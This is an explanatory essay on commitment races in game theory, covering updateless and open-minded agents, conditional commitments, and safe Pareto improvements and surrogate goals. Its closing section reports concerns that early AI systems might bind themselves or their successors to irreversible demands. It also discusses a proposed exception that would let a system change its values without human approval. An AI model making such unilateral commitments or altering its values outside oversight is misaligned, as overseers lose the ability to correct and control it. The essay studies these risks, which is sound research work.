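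Updateless agents can have a reason to race, even if each is only discovering what its algorithm was always going to return and neither decides first. An agent that hasn't finished its calculation is still uncertain about what the other agent will do. If it believes that settling on an aggressive policy now makes the other more likely to yield, it has a reason to stop calculating early. An agent that is updateless about observations but updates on everything it works out is at less risk from its own reasoning if it never lets that reasoning weaken a good policy. But working out what the other agent will do is itself a calculation, and this agent responds to the result.

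Even agents who commit only to resist bullying can end up punishing each other. Kokotajlo imagines two who commit to punish anyone demanding more than a fair share, but who mean different things by "fair". One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of their gains. The other uses the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. For example, suppose both get nothing without a deal. Alice can have anything up to 5 while Bob has 10, but each further unit for her reduces Bob's share by 2. The Nash solution gives Alice 5 and Bob 10, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each about 6.7. If Alice uses Kalai–Smorodinsky and Bob uses Nash, each demands more than the other considers fair, so both punish.

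| Idea of fairness | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 6.67 | 6.67 | 44.4 |

If Alice has committed to accept no less than 6.67, and Bob no less than 10, each sees the other as the bully, and they fight. Both ideas of fairness are reasonable, so this can happen without either of them being greedy or foolish, if each commits before learning that the other might have a different idea of what is fair.

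Kokotajlo writes that when he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on. He is now glad he couldn't actually commit to anything at the time.

### A predictor who may be crazy

In these examples, Alice knew that the other driver might dare no matter what she did. But an agent may leave such a possibility out of her prior because it has never occurred to her. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) study this case in *Open-minded updatelessness*, on LessWrong. In their version of Chicken, the other driver is a predictor who moves first, and Alice sees his move before making her own.

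A *normal* predictor perfectly forecasts Alice's policy and makes his best response to it. He dares if she would swerve on being dared, and swerves if she would dare anyway. A *crazy* predictor always dares. Let p be the prior probability that the predictor is crazy, and suppose first that Alice is aware of both types.

| Alice's policy | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
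| Always dare | He swerves, she gets 0 | He dares, she gets −10 | −10p |
| Swerve if dared | He dares, she gets −1 | He dares, she gets −1 | −1 |

An updateless Alice should swerve when dared if p is above 1/10 and always dare if p is below it. For example, always daring is worth −0.5 when p is 0.05. If the predictor then dares her, she can infer that he is crazy, but she still drives into him. If she followed CDT or EDT, she would swerve when dared, whatever p was, so a normal predictor would always dare her.

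### When the possibility is new

Now suppose that Alice has never thought of a crazy predictor. Her policy is to dare whatever happens, and she is certain that the predictor will swerve. But he dares, and she realizes for the first time that some predictors might dare regardless of her policy.

This is *awareness growth*, which means coming to conceive of a possibility that one's prior did not contain. Conditioning can't give the new type any probability, because Alice was certain that the predictor was normal. UDT as usually stated doesn't cover the case either, since its prior is supposed to include every possibility.

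Macé and colleagues distinguish two ways to extend updatelessness to an agent who becomes aware of a new possibility. An agent is *closed-mindedly* updateless if she ignores the new possibility and keeps to her current plan. She is *open-mindedly* updateless if she works out what prior she should have had at the start, had she been aware of everything she is aware of now, and then follows the policy that is best under that prior among those consistent with what she has already done.

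The closed-minded Alice dares, and she crashes if the predictor is crazy. She is dynamically consistent, but her plan may not cover a situation she hadn't thought of when she made it.

The open-minded Alice has to decide what p should have been. If she splits her prior evenly between types she can't tell apart, she sets p at 1/2. Always daring would then have been worth −5, so she swerves. Macé and colleagues offer this rule only as a simple illustration. They think it would be slightly more realistic for her to consider how such predictors might come to exist and how common they would be as a result.

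She is still updateless, because she doesn't condition on having been dared. If she concludes that p should have been 0.05, she keeps daring, just as she would if she had known about crazy predictors from the beginning. Her new prior differs from her old one only because it covers more possibilities.

There is no accepted rule for setting that prior. One proposal, *reverse Bayesianism*, is that an agent who becomes aware of a new possibility should preserve the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones. If the agent gave two old possibilities 0.75 and 0.25, and now gives the new one 0.2, the old ones should become 0.6 and 0.2. But this rule doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get, which is what Alice needs to know. Its critics add that becoming aware of something can be evidence about the old possibilities, in which case their ratio should change.

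### How a normal predictor exploits an open mind

Suppose Alice is open-minded and would set p above 1/10 if the crazy type occurred to her. A normal predictor can foresee this. If he swerves, she will never think of crazy predictors, and she will dare. If he dares, she will think of them, revise her prior and swerve. So he dares, even though he isn't crazy, and Alice swerves.

To describe her policy fully, we need three situations, because what she is aware of matters as well as what she sees.

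| Situation | Closed-minded Alice | Open-minded Alice |
|---|---|---|
| He swerves, and she hasn't thought of the crazy type | Dare | Dare |
| He dares, and she hasn't thought of the crazy type | Dare | Dare |
| He dares, and she has thought of the crazy type | Dare | Swerve |
| Result against a normal predictor | 0 | −1 |
| Result against a crazy predictor | −10 | −1 |

Macé and colleagues call an agent *exploitable* if some type of adversary has an interest in increasing her awareness, and the policies she then considers best do worse against him than her old policy would have. The open-minded Alice meets both conditions, since her old policy would have got her 0 against a normal predictor and her new one gets her −1.

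She could avoid this by being open-minded only when it doesn't make her exploitable, and otherwise keeping her old policy. In this game, she would then always dare. If p should have been 1/2, always daring is worth −5 by her revised prior, while swerving when dared is worth −1. In that case she can't have both the best policy and protection from exploitation, because the predictor's move looks the same to her whether he is normal or crazy. To discourage the normal one, she has to be willing to dare in the third situation, and then she also crashes into the crazy one. The two aims don't always conflict, since daring achieves both if, for example, p is below 1/10.

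### Whether the open mind is worth its price

Macé and colleagues prefer the version that sometimes lets others exploit Alice. They think the alternative gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation. If she endorses her revised prior and won't accept a policy that does worse under it, she has to accept that a normal predictor may sometimes exploit her. She would have been in the same position if she had known about both types all along. With p at 1/2, she would have chosen to swerve when dared, and normal predictors would have dared her. On this view, she loses to normal predictors because crazy ones exist.

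One objection is that a commitment is worth less if its maker might revise it. Against an opponent who is certain to be normal, Alice does best if he knows that nothing can change her mind. But this holds only if she can rule out the crazy type, and she only thought she could because that type had not occurred to her. She could reserve some probability for possibilities she hasn't conceived of. That might stop her from committing, but she would still have to decide what to do when she thought of a specific one.

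A more serious objection is that other agents can influence what Alice becomes aware of. If others know that she revises her prior whenever someone behaves strangely, they have a reason to do so. They might commit to strange strategies and expect that, once she notices, she will decide she should have been prepared to give in, so the commitment race continues with agents competing to surprise each other.

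How much she loses depends on how she sets the revised prior. Suppose one predictor in a hundred is actually crazy. If she sets p at 1/100, she keeps daring and loses 0.1 on average. If she gives every new possibility a probability of 1/2, she swerves, normal predictors dare her, and she loses 1 on average. But if one predictor in five is crazy, she does better with p at 1/2, because she loses 1 on average instead of the 2 she would lose by daring.

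So the defence that she is no worse off than a fully aware agent holds only if p is close to what a well-informed agent would have assigned at the start. In particular, she must not raise p just because she has seen somebody act crazily. Macé and colleagues take the method of setting priors as an input to their model and set aside uncertainty about logic. Their argument therefore shows that an open mind is better than a closed one for an agent with good principles for setting priors, but it does not settle whether the same is true for an agent without them.

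An open-minded agent may also want to become closed-minded. Macé and colleagues suggest that staying open-minded might take more computation, lead her to beliefs or preferences she doesn't now endorse, or change how others treat her. For instance, a closed-minded policy may be easier for others to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. They leave it to future work to determine when these reasons are strong enough to justify the change.

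### Commitments that depend on the other side

A driver who throws out her steering wheel commits to driving straight whatever the other driver does. Her commitment could be less dangerous if it depended on the other driver's commitment. For example, suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma mutual cooperation is worth 3 to each player, mutual defection 2, defecting alone 4 and cooperating alone 1. Each player submits a program that can read the other player's program, and that cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. Both players then get 3, and neither can gain by submitting a different program, because the opposing program would defect and leave that player with at most 2.

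This works well when both parties can see which outcome to aim for. When they want different outcomes, they have to agree on one before they can write matching programs. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works on conflict between AI systems, gives an example in its April 2026 research agenda. Two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. Because it takes time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either sees that the other has done the same.

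Each AI could demand 60% *unless* the other has made an incompatible commitment. But if one AI expects the other to exploit this exception by demanding more, it may prefer a commitment without the exception. The open-minded Alice faces the same difficulty, because being willing to back down prevents a disaster if the other side won't, but also encourages the other side to refuse, or to seem as if it will.

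Another remedy is to punish aggression just enough that the aggressor gains nothing from it. Suppose Alice thinks it fair to toss a coin for who dares, which is worth −0.5 to each driver on average. If Bob insists on daring, she dares too with a probability just above 5% and otherwise swerves. Bob then expects slightly less than −0.5, so he would have done better to accept the coin toss. Alice expects about −1.45, compared with −1 if she had simply given in. She must be willing to accept this extra loss after Bob has committed himself, so a follower of CDT who hasn't bound herself can't use the strategy.

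The punishment can be smaller when the two parties disagree less about what is fair. Say Bob honestly believes that he should be the one to dare 60% of the time. Alice can accept this but still dare on his turns with a probability just above one in 60. Bob again expects slightly less than −0.5, and the overall risk of a crash is about 1% instead of 5%.

This doesn't remove every reason to race. Bob may apply the same rule to Alice, or bind himself to punish anyone whose idea of fairness is too far from his own. The strategy also has no effect on a driver who ignores incentives. Against such a driver, Alice runs a 5% risk of crashing. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post, shows how hard a complete solution is to find. It first argued that a party could easily resist being influenced by not simulating the other until it had committed. Within days,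 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and claimed only that the proposal might stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster.

### Safe Pareto improvements

The remedies so far require the parties to agree, at least roughly, on what is fair. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, look for a way to reduce the damage of conflict without such an agreement. In their main example, two countries both want a desert containing oil. Each chooses whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army.

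| | Army, demand | Army, refrain | No army, demand | No army, refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Army, demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Army, refrain** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **No army, demand** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **No army, refrain** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country is better off with an army whatever the other does, so both will raise one. The remaining game resembles Chicken, and they go to war if both make the demand. Each country leaves the decision to a representative it trusts, and neither can predict what the representatives will do.

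The two countries can instead instruct their representatives to raise no army and to treat the outcome where both demand the desert as if it were worth −3 to each, although without armies it is worth 1. The representatives now face a game with the same structure as the armed one, so they should make the same demands as before. If one country would have yielded, it still does, but if they would have gone to war, they now both demand the desert without fighting, and each gets 1 instead of −3.

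Such a change is a *safe Pareto improvement*, meaning that it is certain to leave every party at least as well off as they would be without it. In this example, nobody needs to estimate the chance of war to see that the change is an improvement. The argument assumes only that the representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, that removing such options doesn't change what they choose, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way.

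If the countries disarmed without the instruction to dislike a harmless quarrel, each would do better to demand the desert whatever the other did, and both would get 1. That is better than war, but worse for a country that would have got 2 because the other gave way, so it isn't a safe improvement. Each country must also make its instructions conditional on the other giving matching ones. Otherwise, one country could raise an army and seize the desert.

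The same idea can help a victim of blackmail. Suppose she comes to care about something harmless, such as whether anyone smashes a certain worthless vase, as much as she cares about the original harm of 10. If smashing the vase is slightly easier for the blackmailer, he will threaten the vase instead. He gets paid as often as before, and if she refuses, he destroys only something she didn't originally care about. If c is 0.1 and she always refuses, her average loss by her original values falls from 1 to 0. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this a *surrogate goal*. It doesn't protect victims who pay, since they still lose 5. She must also give in to the new threats as readily as to the old, or the blackmailer would go back to the original one.

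A party may not want to adopt an improvement even if it is safe once everyone has adopted it. The Center lists three risks. A party that accepts an improvement may find that the others now bargain harder because conflict has become less damaging. Others may refuse to take part and bargain harder anyway. And parties may insist on different improvements, which restarts the original dispute.

According to the Center, DiGiovanni and colleagues gave conditions in 2024 under which each party would choose to take part, despite all three risks. With the improvement they describe, no party does worse than it would by fully conceding to the others. Their proof assumes that parties commit independently of each other, can verify what the others would have done in different circumstances, and don't expect those who stay out to punish those who take part. The first assumption excludes the case in a commitment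 race where one party moves first and the other sees it. The Center says unpublished work suggests that the argument may hold without this assumption, but the researchers still need to check.

It is also unclear what "not bargaining harder" should mean. Suppose an agent demands 60% of a pie whether or not her counterpart joins the scheme, but would have demanded only 50% if she had known beforehand that he would stay out. She demands more because she expects him to join, even though his actual choice has no effect on her demand. The Center leaves open whether he should accept this. The answer affects when an agent has to adopt surrogate goals, because they may work only if she adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments.

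Recent work relaxes some of the other requirements. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study promises whose breach anyone can detect by watching the game, including promises of disarmament, which rule out certain actions. Each party can then tell whether the other kept its word without inspecting the other's program, although detecting a breach afterwards is of little use if the damage is done. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, consider someone who can choose which game a group will play but can't tell which equilibrium the group will reach. They look for ways to infer that one game is better than another without predicting the result of either.

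### Early AI systems

Much of this literature comes from researchers worried about conflict between AI systems. They fear that an early system might bind itself or its successors before it understands bargaining well enough. Kokotajlo points out that software could make lasting commitments more easily than people can, because someone only has to change the code. Macé and colleagues add that an early system may not have thought of ideas of fairness that its counterparts hold, and that pressure to commit first would leave it little time to discover them.

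The Center on Long-Term Risk expects that advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without special encouragement, but it worries that early decisions could prevent this. For example, developers might forbid a system to change its values without human approval. If a conflict had left no humans to ask, the system couldn't adopt a surrogate goal. The Center proposes an exception for that case, but the exception would weaken a rule meant to keep the system's values under control.

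The evidence for this concern is almost all arguments and theoretical models. Kokotajlo wrote in 2019 that he wasn't certain commitment races were a big problem. In its agenda, the Center plans to develop tests of whether current AI models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer ones, but it reports only anecdotal evidence that models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements. The Center also warns that training AI systems to avoid rash commitments could make them delay useful ones.
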